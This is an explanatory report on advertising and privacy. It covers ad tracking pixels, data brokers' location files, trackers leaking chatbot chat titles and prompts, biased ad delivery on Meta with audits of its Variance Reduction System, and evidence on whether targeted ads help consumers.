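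It is uncertain how many people would leave because of ads. In Forrester's poll of 409 people who use AI to answer questions, 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads, and only 6% would switch to a paid one. OpenAI reports no effect on its measures of trust and says people rarely dismiss the ads, but it has published no figures. People also may not bother to dismiss a card they can ignore. Both findings concern labelled ads outside the answer. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), the most common worry about ads inside the replies was the loss of trust and objectivity.

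Users can punish a company for steering them only if they find out. Lurie and her colleagues could count ChatGPT's ads because each one had a label. To find promotion hidden in a model's advice, auditors would need to see the model's instructions or compare many answers. Salvi and colleagues therefore recommend independent audits of the instructions companies give their models.

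## What does ad targeting reveal about people, and to whom?

The data that companies collect to choose ads can harm people even if they ignore every ad, because it can reach others who aren't trying to sell them anything. This differs from a chatbot's sales pitch, which does harm only if it influences someone.

### What does a tracker record?

Suppose a man books an appointment on a clinic's website. If the clinic advertises on Facebook, its site may contain the Meta Pixel, code that reports visitors' actions to Meta so that the clinic can see which ads led to bookings. *PixelConfig* (Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq, 2026) reverse-engineers the code and shows that, by default, the pixel reports each page he opens, the text on the buttons he clicks and the site's own description of the page. It can also report searches, purchases and anything else the clinic defines as an event.

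Meta then has to work out who he is. If he has logged in to Facebook in the same browser, the browser can send Meta a cookie containing his Facebook user number with each report. This is a third-party cookie, which belongs to a company other than the site he is visiting. Some browsers restrict third-party cookies, so since 2018 the Pixel has also stored cookies under the clinic's own domain, which those restrictions don't affect. A clinic can also let the Pixel collect what he types into forms, such as his email address, phone number and date of birth.

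Ghani and colleagues examined archived copies of 18,000 health websites and 10,000 popular sites from 2017 to 2024. Adoption of the Meta Pixel's automatic reporting of clicks and page details reached up to 98.4%, as did adoption of its extra cookies, largely because both are default settings. A clinic that only wanted to count its bookings may therefore have sent Meta much more information than it intended. On some health sites, the Pixel recorded steps in booking an appointment or clicks on buttons that named conditions such as erectile dysfunction.

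In 2023, Meta introduced a restricted mode for its Pixel that is supposed to withhold custom details and shorten each web address to the site's domain. At most 34.3% of the health sites used it, and some of those also ran another Pixel without the restriction. Even when the mode works, a fertility clinic's domain name reveals a good deal about the visitor.

OpenAI now offers shops a pixel too. The developer Schipper (2026) reports in *You installed OpenAI's tracker yourself* that when a visitor's browser requests the pixel's code, it sends OpenAI a cookie tied to the visitor's ChatGPT account. This happens before the shop's consent setting can take effect. The cookie lets OpenAI connect a ChatGPT account with visits to shops, though OpenAI doesn't show advertisers people's chats.

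### Guessing what nobody disclosed

Companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary behaviour by combining weak clues. Suppose 200 of a shop's 10,000 customers are pregnant. Of the pregnant customers, 40% buy unscented hand cream, compared with 4% of the others, and 30% buy zinc tablets, compared with 5% of the others. The two purchases are otherwise unrelated.

| Customers | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Share pregnant |
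|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Bought the cream | 80 | 392 | 17% |
| Bought both | 24 | about 20 | 55% |

The shop has missed most of its pregnant customers, and almost half of the people on its final list are not pregnant. But a pram company would still pay for the list, because the people on it are about 27 times as likely to be pregnant as the average customer. The wrong guesses can also hurt people, for example if one of the 20 who are not pregnant has just had a miscarriage.

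Data companies sell such groups ready-made. Hogan and colleagues quote audience labels including "heavy buyers of pregnancy tests", "receptive to emotional messaging" and "strugglers and strivers – credit reliant". *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung* reports that the industry sorts people into 650,000 categories. The labels are guesses that may be wrong, and sellers have a reason to make their data sound precise, as Cambridge Analytica did.

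People may not notice when a company guesses correctly. According to the same article, the European Commission's study of online advertising cites evidence that people who find targeting too invasive may avoid the brand. An advertiser that knows about a pregnancy therefore has some reason to be discreet about it.

Tracking may also change what people read. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that people who suspect companies are watching them might hesitate to look up an illness or read about certain political subjects. This "chilling effect" can occur even if the companies' inferences about them are wrong and the ads don't persuade them.

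### How do the data reach strangers?

Real-time bidding sends data about the viewer to every company invited to bid. OpenRTB, the industry's common format for bid requests, has fields for the page or app in use, the device's model, IP address and location, and identifiers for the person or phone. Some requests leave some of these fields blank.

Dachwitz, Meineck and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting the EU*, report that apps that auction ad space send users' information to "dozens or even hundreds" of companies. If an app shows someone 40 ads a day and invites 100 companies to bid on each, it sends out 4,000 copies of that person's data a day, at least 3,960 of which go to companies that don't win the auction.

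Some recipients also sell the data to brokers. Brokers can also get data more directly, from companies that pay developers to put tracking code into their apps. Developers told the reporters that they noticed the extra revenue but often didn't know who received their users' data.

### The Databroker Files

*Targeting the EU* is part of the Databroker Files, a series of investigations by the German news site netzpolitik.org, the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and other media. The reporters asked data brokers for the free samples of phone location data that brokers offer to attract subscribers. Two new samples linked about 278 million locations in Belgium to 2.6 million advertising IDs, an average of just over 100 locations per ID. Apple's and Google's systems assign these IDs to phones for advertisers. The most recent sample dated from July 2025, according to heise online's *Espionage via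 Online Gray Market*.

| Place | Locations recorded | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission headquarters | about 2,000 | 264 |
| European Parliament | about 5,800 | 756 |
| NATO headquarters | 9,600 | 543 |

The records contained no names, but a phone's owner was not hard to identify. The advertising ID links all of a phone's locations, which cluster around the owner's home and workplace. If the home is a detached house, the owner's name may be on the doorbell or in a telephone directory. The reporters used this method to find the private addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. One was a top official in a unit under the Commission's president, and the data also showed where in the building the official's office was. Two of the five confirmed that the data were correct.

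Some of the totals probably exaggerate the exposure. The devices in the Parliament may include visitors' phones, and brokers sometimes add fake IDs to make their files look larger. The data also covers some people more fully than others. A digital rights campaigner who gave the reporters her advertising ID appeared only once, while the data on a Belgian journalist showed his home and where he had been on holiday, although he had tried to avoid tracking. But a spy may need only one official's address. These files were also only free samples, and paying subscribers get a constant supply of new data, which can also show visits to clinics, places of worship, trade union offices and brothels.

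Governments also buy advertising data. The American company Babel Street sells a tool, Locate X, that reportedly lets police follow individual phones, and the US deportation agency ICE reportedly uses advertising data. The European Commission said it was "concerned" and sent its staff new guidance on their phones' ad-tracking settings.

### What does a comment on an ad give away?

People can also identify themselves to an advertiser by responding to an ad. Facebook promises not to tell advertisers who its users are, and TikTok says it gives users of its analytics services only aggregated statistics. In *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises* (2026), Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues tested these claims by placing an ad on TikTok in December 2025 and a nearly identical one on Facebook and Instagram in January 2026.

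| Platform | Shown | Comments visible to advertiser | Reactions visible to advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 11,667 views | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Facebook | about 13,755 accounts | none received | 4 of 4 |
| Instagram | 17,546 accounts | 10 of 11 | 8 of 14 |

The researchers could see the usernames or profile names and the photos of most people who responded, including some with private accounts. An advertiser can learn more from a username than other viewers can, because the advertiser knows which audience it selected. Meta lets advertisers select by household income, postcode and the age of a person's children. If a lender chooses a low-income audience and a woman comments "How do I apply?", the lender can connect her account with a low income, though she may not know that the ad was targeted by income.

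The experiment revealed nothing so sensitive, because the researchers targeted all American adults and the ad explained what would happen to people who interacted with it. It shows that advertisers can learn about people this way, but not how often they do. Automated targeting should reduce this leak, since an advertiser that lets the software find its customers doesn't know why the software chose a particular person. But a company that uploads its own list of, say, former patients knows that the people who respond are former patients.

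### Trackers in the chat window

Many people tell chatbots things they would never post under an ad. In May 2026, researchers led by the Spanish institute IMDEA Networks tested nine chatbots in Spain with questions about a medical condition (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, 2026). All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent such companies chat titles, links, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier for the user.

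Chatbot sites can reveal users' questions to trackers by accident. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), an independent audit of 42 chatbots, found that trackers on these sites read the page's title, as they do on any other site. On a news site the title is a public headline, but on a chatbot site it is often an automatic summary of what the user has just asked, such as a question about anxiety medication. Twenty-one of the chatbots passed titles to trackers, and nine passed on prompts word for word. Thirteen of the general-purpose chatbots leaked something about the chat, and 11 of those also gave trackers the user's email address. The researchers accepted every cookie request, so these figures describe what happens to people who click "accept".

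When the IMDEA researchers rejected cookies, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active, according to Rijo (2026) in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. The count covers analytics and technical monitoring as well as advertising, and includes Google's own services inside Google's chatbot, so it doesn't show that rejecting cookies stops only a fifth of the leaks. The researchers' project page, LeakyLM, shows more clearly what rejecting cookies achieved on four services in the spring.

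| Service | Data passed on | Effect of rejecting cookies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free accounts | Chat title and link to Google Analytics | None |
| Claude | Email address and chat link, set up to go to 11 advertising and marketing services | Stopped this, but a customer-support company still got chat links |
| Grok | Chat title and link to Meta, TikTok and Google | Stopped Meta and TikTok, but not Google Analytics |
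| Perplexity | Email address and chat link to Datadog, a monitoring company | None |

Perplexity had also been sending chat links to Meta. It stopped on 3 April 2026, three days after a class action over its trackers began in the United States.

It is hard to say how much the recipients learned. A link to a Claude or ChatGPT chat normally opens only for its owner, whereas anyone with the link could open a Grok chat by default. The blogger ndurner, in a reply also called *LeakyLM*, objects that only Grok and some Perplexity links could expose the text of a chat, and that the IMDEA researchers' May report overstated the problem relative to its evidence. The objection is fair about links, but a chat's title can reveal a diagnosis even if nobody opens the chat. The researchers acknowledged in the May report that there was no evidence of trackers reading conversations.

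For the later paper, the researchers also put links to their own web pages into Grok chats, and the pages received visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*. These visits don't show that an advertising company opened the links, since Grok's own systems could have opened some of them.

Some services disguised the email addresses by hashing them, which turns each one into a fixed string of characters. Cornelißen points out that this offers little protection, because an ad platform can hash the addresses it already holds and look for matches. Paying for a subscription made no clear difference either.

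### Can better technology keep the data private?

Engineers have proposed ways to choose ads and measure their results while sending people's data to fewer companies. With on-device targeting, a woman's phone would record that she had looked at running shoes and pick a shoe ad itself. With aggregated measurement, the shop would learn that an ad led to about 300 sales, but not who the buyers were. Differential privacy adds random noise to such totals so that they are almost the same whether or not any one person's data are included.

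These methods could stop much of the flow of personal data through ad auctions, but apps could still sell their users' locations directly, and people who comment on an ad would still reveal their names.

Google was well placed to introduce them because it makes Chrome, the most popular browser. In 2020, it announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years, and it began building replacements under the name Privacy Sandbox. It postponed the change several times, then abandoned it in July 2024 and proposed letting users choose instead. In April 2025, it decided not to add a new prompt for that choice, and in October 2025 it retired most of the replacements, including its tools for on-device targeting and ad measurement. Chrome users who want to block third-party cookies still have to do it in the settings. Blocking them for everyone would have made tracking harder,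 but the Meta Pixel's extra cookies suggest that companies would have found ways around it.

Hogan and colleagues prove that no advertising system can be both useful to advertisers and perfectly private, because advertisers expect to learn which ads work on which people. Suppose a meal-kit company tests two pictures, one with children and one without, by showing each to 10,000 people. The picture with children brings in 300 subscribers and the other brings in 200. Randomly adding or subtracting ten or so from each total hides whether any one person subscribed, but the company can still see which picture did better, and may conclude that many people in its audience have young children. If the random changes were larger, the company would need a larger campaign to learn the same thing.

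Differential privacy is designed to allow this kind of conclusion about a group, and it doesn't prevent a company from applying the conclusion to each member. This is fairly harmless when the company sells meal kits, but a lender could run the same test on the "credit reliant" audience to find out which wording gets people in debt to borrow more, without learning anyone's name.

Technology that keeps personal data private therefore does little to prevent manipulation. A phone could infer from its owner's late-night browsing that she was depressed and show her an ad at her lowest moment, without ever sending the inference to anyone. The ad would affect her in the same way as if the inference had been shared.

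Hogan and colleagues suggest that measurement systems should consider both how much information the results reveal and how sensitive the audience is. For example, a system could refuse to report results for ads aimed at people in debt, so that lenders couldn't use those results to refine their pitch. This would work best when the advertiser names its audience. If a lender asks only for loan applications and the delivery system finds the people in debt, the audience may have no label to trigger the rule.

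## Does ad delivery treat groups unfairly?

An ad delivery system can sort people by race or sex without data that labels them that way, just as it can find people in debt without a label for debt. This matters most for ads that offer a home, a job, a loan or a college place, because people who never see the offer can't take it up.

Advertisers can discriminate through targeting, when they choose the audience. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. Platforms have since removed many such options for housing, job and credit ads. But the platform's own predictions can skew who sees an ad, even if a landlord selects every adult in the city. The landlord can't easily detect the skew, because Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad.

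Advertising data still carries information about race after race is removed from the targeting options. In 2019, Facebook settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance and agreed to restrict its targeting tools for housing ads. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues later audited Facebook's lookalike tool and its replacement, Special Ad Audiences, and still found demographic bias.

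### How a neutral audience becomes skewed

Suppose a garage advertises for mechanics to all adults in a city and bids $2 per click. The platform predicts that 1.5% of men and 0.9% of women will click, so the ad scores 3 cents for a man and 1.8 cents for a woman in the auction. If the best rival ad scores 2 cents for everyone, the garage wins every auction to show an ad to a man and none to show one to a woman. The predicted click rate is only 40% lower for women, but each auction has a single winner, so a moderate difference in predictions can become a much larger difference in who sees the ad. Real predictions and rival bids vary from person to person, which makes the result less extreme.

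Prices can skew delivery even when the predictions are equal. Suppose 1.2% of men and 1.2% of women would click, which gives the garage's job ad a score of 2.4 cents for everyone. If clothing and cosmetics companies value women's attention enough to raise the score needed to reach a woman to 2.8 cents, while reaching a man still takes only 2 cents, the job ad again reaches only men.

The picture and wording also affect who sees the ad, as with the subscription ad that showed children. A photo of a man in overalls, for example, may lead the software to show the ad to more men. An advertiser can change the photo but can't control what rivals pay.

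Corpus and Koenecke (2026) add in *Into the Unknown* that groups do differ in how often they respond to some ads. Ad delivery based on accurate predictions can therefore still keep most women from hearing about a job.

### Separating the software from everything else

Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google's ad system was more likely to show ads for arrest records with Black people's names than with white people's. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker later studied an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach both sexes equally. More men than women saw it, which they attributed to the higher price of reaching women. These studies showed that delivery could be skewed, but they could not isolate the effect of the platform's predictions.

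In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues solved this problem by running two ads at the same time for the same audience and comparing who saw each. Suppose women make up 30% of the viewers of a mechanic ad and 80% of the viewers of a nursery ad. Neither the number of women online that day nor the general price of reaching them can explain the 50-point gap, because both ads faced the same conditions. The researchers found that Facebook skewed the delivery of job and housing ads by race and sex. In a test with ads for ordinary products, more than 80% of the people who saw bodybuilding ads were men.

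A study by Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann showed that qualifications could not account for the skew in job ads, as the researchers explain in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2025). When ads for mechanics and nursery workers reach different people, a platform could reply that the jobs need different qualifications and that it was only finding suitable candidates. The researchers therefore paired jobs that required identical qualifications but came from employers whose existing workforces differed by sex. For instance, two delivery firms might both require a driving licence, though one employs mostly men and the other mostly women. If more men see the first firm's ad, qualifications are not the reason.

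The campaign group Global Witness ran a simpler test, in which it advertised real vacancies and let Facebook's delivery system select who saw the ads. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the people who saw an ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw one for psychologists. The group did not control for qualifications, but an uneven mix of men and women on Facebook could not have produced skews this large in both directions.

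Race is harder to audit than sex because Meta doesn't report the race of an ad's viewers. In a few American states, researchers can use public voter records that list each voter's race. They upload an audience of Black people from some regions and white people from others, so they can infer viewers' race from Meta's report on where they live. Elsewhere, auditors have to guess race from surnames and addresses, and Imana and colleagues show that the errors hide skew. If a platform shows an ad to 30% of Black people and 20% of white people, but a fifth of each group has the wrong label, the auditor will measure 28% and 22%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, which a small study may miss.

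### Which college finds you?

American for-profit colleges have drawn criticism for recruiting heavily among racial minorities and leaving many graduates with poor financial prospects. Black students make up 25% of the student body at these colleges and 14% at public ones. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, tested whether Meta's delivery system reproduces this pattern.

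The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also had fairly open admissions and online degrees. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are. Both accept almost everyone who applies. They then advertised each pair to the same audience of Black and white adults.

When the ads used neutral pictures and text, Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black people, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three pairs. The skew grew when the researchers used realistic ads like the colleges' own, which is direct evidence that an ad's content affects who sees it. In a further test, Meta also showed relatively more Black people the ads for three colleges that had already faced legal scrutiny over their recruitment or marketing.

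These results are strong evidence that delivery is skewed, but weaker evidence of the cause. A Black viewer may be more likely to know someone who studied at Strayer, and so more likely to click. The researchers reduced this problem by avoiding elite colleges and choosing audiences in states with no particular tie to the colleges in the ads, but they couldn't remove it. In American law, the cause may not matter at first. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended them, and the platform then has to justify it.

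### The settlement with Meta

The US Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, and announced a settlement the same day. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the housing law. Meta took in about that much every 22 seconds in 2024, so the required change to its software mattered more than the penalty. Meta stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing and built what it calls the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

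The system compares two sets of figures. One is the share of an ad's showings that each group receives. The other is the share that group receives of all ads shown to the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's selections, over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of this ad − share of all ads|

Suppose men receive 45% of all ads shown to a landlord's eligible audience but 65% of the showings of the landlord's ad. Women then receive 55% of all ads and 35% of the showings of the landlord's ad, so the variance is ½ × (20% + 20%) = 20%. Meta would have to move one in five showings of the landlord's ad from men to women to match the split for all ads.

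Meta makes the correction by changing bids. If the landlord's ad scores 1.8 cents for a woman and a rival scores 2 cents, multiplying the landlord's bid by 1.2 raises its score to almost 2.2 cents and wins the slot. The software that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of variance, but not the viewer's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment tends to reduce the gap. To measure the variance, Meta takes people's sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes.

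The settlement requires 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 showings to have a variance below 10% for sex, and 81% to have one below 10% for race. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, verified that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024. Meta proposed the reviewer, subject to the government's consent, and pays it. Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies. Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

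Imana, Shen and colleagues point out several ways a company could meet these targets without helping many people. The variance formula counts showings, not people, so an ad that reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times would get a perfect score of zero. The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of almost 33,000 political ads on Meta, the largest 19% received 79% of the showings. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the largest ads, which would leave most showings uncorrected. The researchers found no evidence that Meta does this, but the reviewer doesn't check for it.

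### Testing the system from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues also ran the first independent experiments on the system. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, so the researchers could not switch the system off for real ones. Instead, they ran six other ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, each with and without a false "housing" label, which should trigger the correction. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, to an audience of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, balanced by race and sex. They ran 36 pairs in all, half to measure delivery by race and half to measure it by sex.

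The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the label. With the label, it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The experiment provides less evidence about sex, because the variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the correction.

The result for race is convincing but slightly circular. The researchers couldn't see how many ads Meta had shown each group, so they estimated the proper mix by averaging the results of the corrected ads, which were bound to be fairly close to that estimate. Still, with the label, ads for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women reached nearly the same racial mix of viewers, which is what the system should achieve.

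Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. To test these two categories, the researchers ran the hair-product ad under each label with three audiences.

| Label on the hair-product ad | Black share of showings |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated proper share was 42%. The ads with a job or credit label therefore failed to meet the 10% limit and did little better than ads with no label. This test used only one product, and the results might differ for a real job ad. But Imana and colleagues reasonably conclude that Meta's voluntary correction is much weaker than the one the law requires. In January 2025, Meta replaced the credit label with a broader one for financial products and services, according to its developer notes, *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* (2025).

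Averaged over the 36 pairs, the correction triggered by the housing label also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. A landlord whose budget would have reached 10,000 people would reach about 9,000 with the label. This happens because the system bids more for people it would otherwise have passed over and gives up some of the people who are cheapest to reach.

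Meta could have absorbed that cost by charging less for the corrected showings, but it passed it on to advertisers, and so indirectly to people looking for homes. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the corrected version. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else.

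Imana and colleagues then tried a cruder method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of 36 further comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person, than Meta's system did. Ordinary advertisers could not easily copy this method because they seldom know their audience's race, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates of race it already makes. The experiments were small, and a $20,000 campaign might produce different results, but they are evidence that fairer delivery can cost less than Meta's version.

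### When the platform doesn't know who you are

Splitting a budget by group leaves out people whose group the platform can't identify. Corpus and Koenecke studied this problem with an American state agency that used Google search ads to promote a website for small businesses. Women own fewer businesses than men, and the agency wanted both sexes to see the ads equally often. Google labels its users male, female or unknown. The unknown group may include more poor people, who tend to leave fewer traces online, and more non-binary people. Advertisers can't target this group separately, but they can include it when they target men or women.

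The agency had run two campaigns for 31 weeks, one to get as many clicks as possible and the other to get people to click again once they reached the site. For six weeks, the researchers replaced them with split campaigns, some of which included unknown users. The table gives men's share of the showings, leaving out people Google couldn't label.

| Audience | Clicks campaign | Second-click campaign |
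|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Split by sex, unknown users included | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| Split by sex, unknown users excluded | 52.2% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke recommend including unknown users in the split campaigns as a compromise. This kept those users in the audience and cost less than splitting without them, though more than the original campaigns. But it barely changed who saw the clicks campaign, and the 0.3-point improvement could be due to chance. The split and original campaigns also ran at different times of year.

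In the original campaigns, men clicked on the ads more often, but women were slightly more likely to go on to use the site. An agency that told Google to maximise clicks therefore reached more men, even though women were at least as likely to benefit. An advertiser can sometimes reduce skew by choosing a goal closer to what it wants.

### Are equal shares the right standard?

Meta's system is designed to achieve statistical parity, which here means that each group's share of an ad's views matches its share of all ad views by the eligible audience. A rival standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would want the offer have the same chance of seeing it, regardless of group.

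Equal shares and equality of opportunity can conflict even when predictions are perfect. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women live near the garage, 300 of the men and 100 of the women would like the job, and the garage can afford to reach 300 people. Under equal shares, the ad reaches 150 men and 150 women. Every interested woman sees it, but only half the interested men do, and 50 showings go to women who don't want the job. Under equality of opportunity, the ad reaches 225 men and 75 women, all of them interested, which is three quarters of the interested people in each group.

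This is the main argument against equal shares. Joachim Baumann and colleagues showed that when groups respond at different rates, requiring equal shares makes ads less effective even if the platform predicts perfectly. In a later thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann identifies cases where rules meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. The evaluation of Meta's system suggests that levelling down can happen in practice too.

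The main argument for equal shares is that a platform can only infer who wants a job from who has clicked on similar ads, which depends partly on who saw them. If few women see ads for mechanics, few will apply, and the model will predict that women aren't interested. Equal shares interrupt this cycle and are easy to check, whereas equality of opportunity relies on the disputed predictions.

Equal shares therefore seem a sensible default for ads for housing, jobs and credit, where missing an offer can harm people and past exclusion has shaped the data. They make little sense for a hair product designed for Black women. They are also the wrong remedy for harmful products. If a college leaves its graduates in debt and without better jobs, showing its ads to more white people spreads the harm more evenly without reducing it. The same is true of the scam ads discussed earlier.

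Even for housing and jobs, someone has to choose the baseline. Meta uses the people who already see ads on its platform, while the state agency wanted to match the state's population. A city with a history of segregated housing might reasonably want to do more than match either. Whatever the baseline, it would be better to count the people who see an ad instead of the times it is shown, and to require that the correction not shrink the ad's total audience.

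Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributive Justice*, object that all these standards measure who sees an ad but not what people learn from it. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of their own experience. Ads can contribute to this by leaving a group without useful information, as when campaigns about Alzheimer's disease go to older people and a younger person with early symptoms doesn't recognise them. They can also mislead a group by repeating a simplified message, as when ads list such broad symptoms of ADHD that many viewers wrongly conclude they have it. Showing misleading ads equally to every group would not fix this second problem, because the ads would still mislead people.

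The idea addresses a real gap, but the evidence for it is thin. Quaresmini and colleagues illustrate it with British surveys about AIDS advertising from 1986 and 1987. Heterosexual respondents were less likely than homosexual ones to report seeing a lot of the campaign, and people who had seen it were more likely to report moderate or no change in their behaviour than a substantial change. These surveys long predate online targeting and show only correlations. The researchers also simulated an ad system that takes understanding into account. When they gave understanding a large weight without also requiring fair shares, the system concentrated its ads on the disadvantaged group, which could cause the overexposure they warn about. Their proposal therefore supplements equal shares rather than replacing them. A regulator would also need to measure what people understood from an ad, which is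 much harder than counting how often it was shown.

### Recent rulings

Equality bodies in Europe have begun to hold Meta responsible for skewed ad delivery but have not settled exactly what fair delivery would be. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook had reinforced stereotypes by showing ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this, as Carlotta Dotto reported for CNN. The institute accepted that Global Witness's tests were enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Campaigners can therefore use outside audits to start a case without access to the platform's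 data.

France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

In the United States, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in February 2025. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black people and ads for public colleges towards white people, the same claim that the 2024 audit tested. On 24 July 2025, a District of Columbia court refused to dismiss the case, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, from the Washington Lawyers' Committee, one of the organisations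 representing the plaintiff. The decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Meta discriminated. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, by a former employee of the group leading the lawsuit, argues that the case shows how states can apply their civil rights laws to algorithms. If the case goes further, the two sides could test the audit's findings against Meta's delivery records, which the researchers never had.

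## Do targeted ads leave people better or worse off?

Showing an ad to every group equally helps people only if the ad does them some good. A fair test would compare people's lives with more and less targeting, including what they buy, what they pay, which services stay free and what distresses them. No experiment has compared all of these, but researchers have measured some of them. The results suggest that the typical user gains or loses little, that small sellers gain a lot, and that the worst harms fall on a minority of people and so barely show up in averages.

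### What sellers gain

Facebook relies partly on "off-site" data, such as purchases on other companies' websites, to find likely buyers for a shop's ad (Becker Friedman Institute, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*).

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. These advertisers had asked Meta to find likely buyers, and Meta learns who they are from the purchases that shops' websites report. For a small part of the traffic, the researchers had Meta look for likely clickers instead, since it can observe clicks without outside data. Under both methods, they withheld the ads from random groups to count the customers gained because of the ads.

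The median cost of a new customer was $38.16 with the purchase data and would have been $49.93, or 31% more, without it. So $1,000 bought about 26 extra customers with the data and would have bought about 20 without it. A shop that makes $45 on each new customer before advertising costs would earn about $7 per customer with the data. Without it, the shop would lose about $5 per customer and presumably stop advertising. Losing the data hurt small advertisers disproportionately.

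The sample is unusually broad. Wernerfelt and colleagues report that 94% of the advertisers they notified stayed in the experiment, and that these advertisers came from 161 countries. One of the researchers worked at Meta. The experiment changed only what Meta's model predicted, not the information it had about viewers, so losing all outside data could cost advertisers more. But platforms might eventually find something better than clicks to predict.

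Wernerfelt and colleagues say their results don't measure social welfare. A new customer for one shoe shop may be a lost customer for another, and the experiment measures only the gain. If both shops buy ads to defend their share, they can end up with the same customers as before but have paid Meta for the ads. In a critical review of the research, *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. They also cite a field experiment in which the ad platform contributed 4.35% of the profit from an ad and charged the merchant about 8.12%.

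The experiment offers a hint that some buyers were satisfied. Six months later, the ads that used off-site data had won more long-term customers per dollar, and people seldom go back to a shop that disappointed them. But the advantage was smaller for long-term customers than for customers in general. In a 2023 version of the analysis, losing the data raised the median cost of a customer by 35% and the cost of a long-term customer by only 16%. Some of the extra buyers the data helped find seem not to have come back.

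### Are the advertised products a good buy?

Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022), in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, compared products in ads with what people could have found by searching. They asked 487 Americans to send in links to three ads each from websites that usually carry behavioural ads, then searched for a competing product for each ad. Some days later, each participant rated the advertised products, the competing ones and some random ones from other participants' ads.

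The competing products cost 10% less on average, but participants thought the advertised products were of higher quality, so the price difference doesn't prove the ads were a bad deal. A better comparison uses the 609 identical products that several shops sold. If an ad offered headphones for $100, the other sellers on the first page of search results charged about $108 on average, and the cheapest charged about $93. The paper's abstract mentions only that identical products cost more in ads, which is true only compared with the cheapest seller. With nearly five other sellers on the page, at least one will usually charge less than any given shop, so this result does not show that advertisers overcharge.

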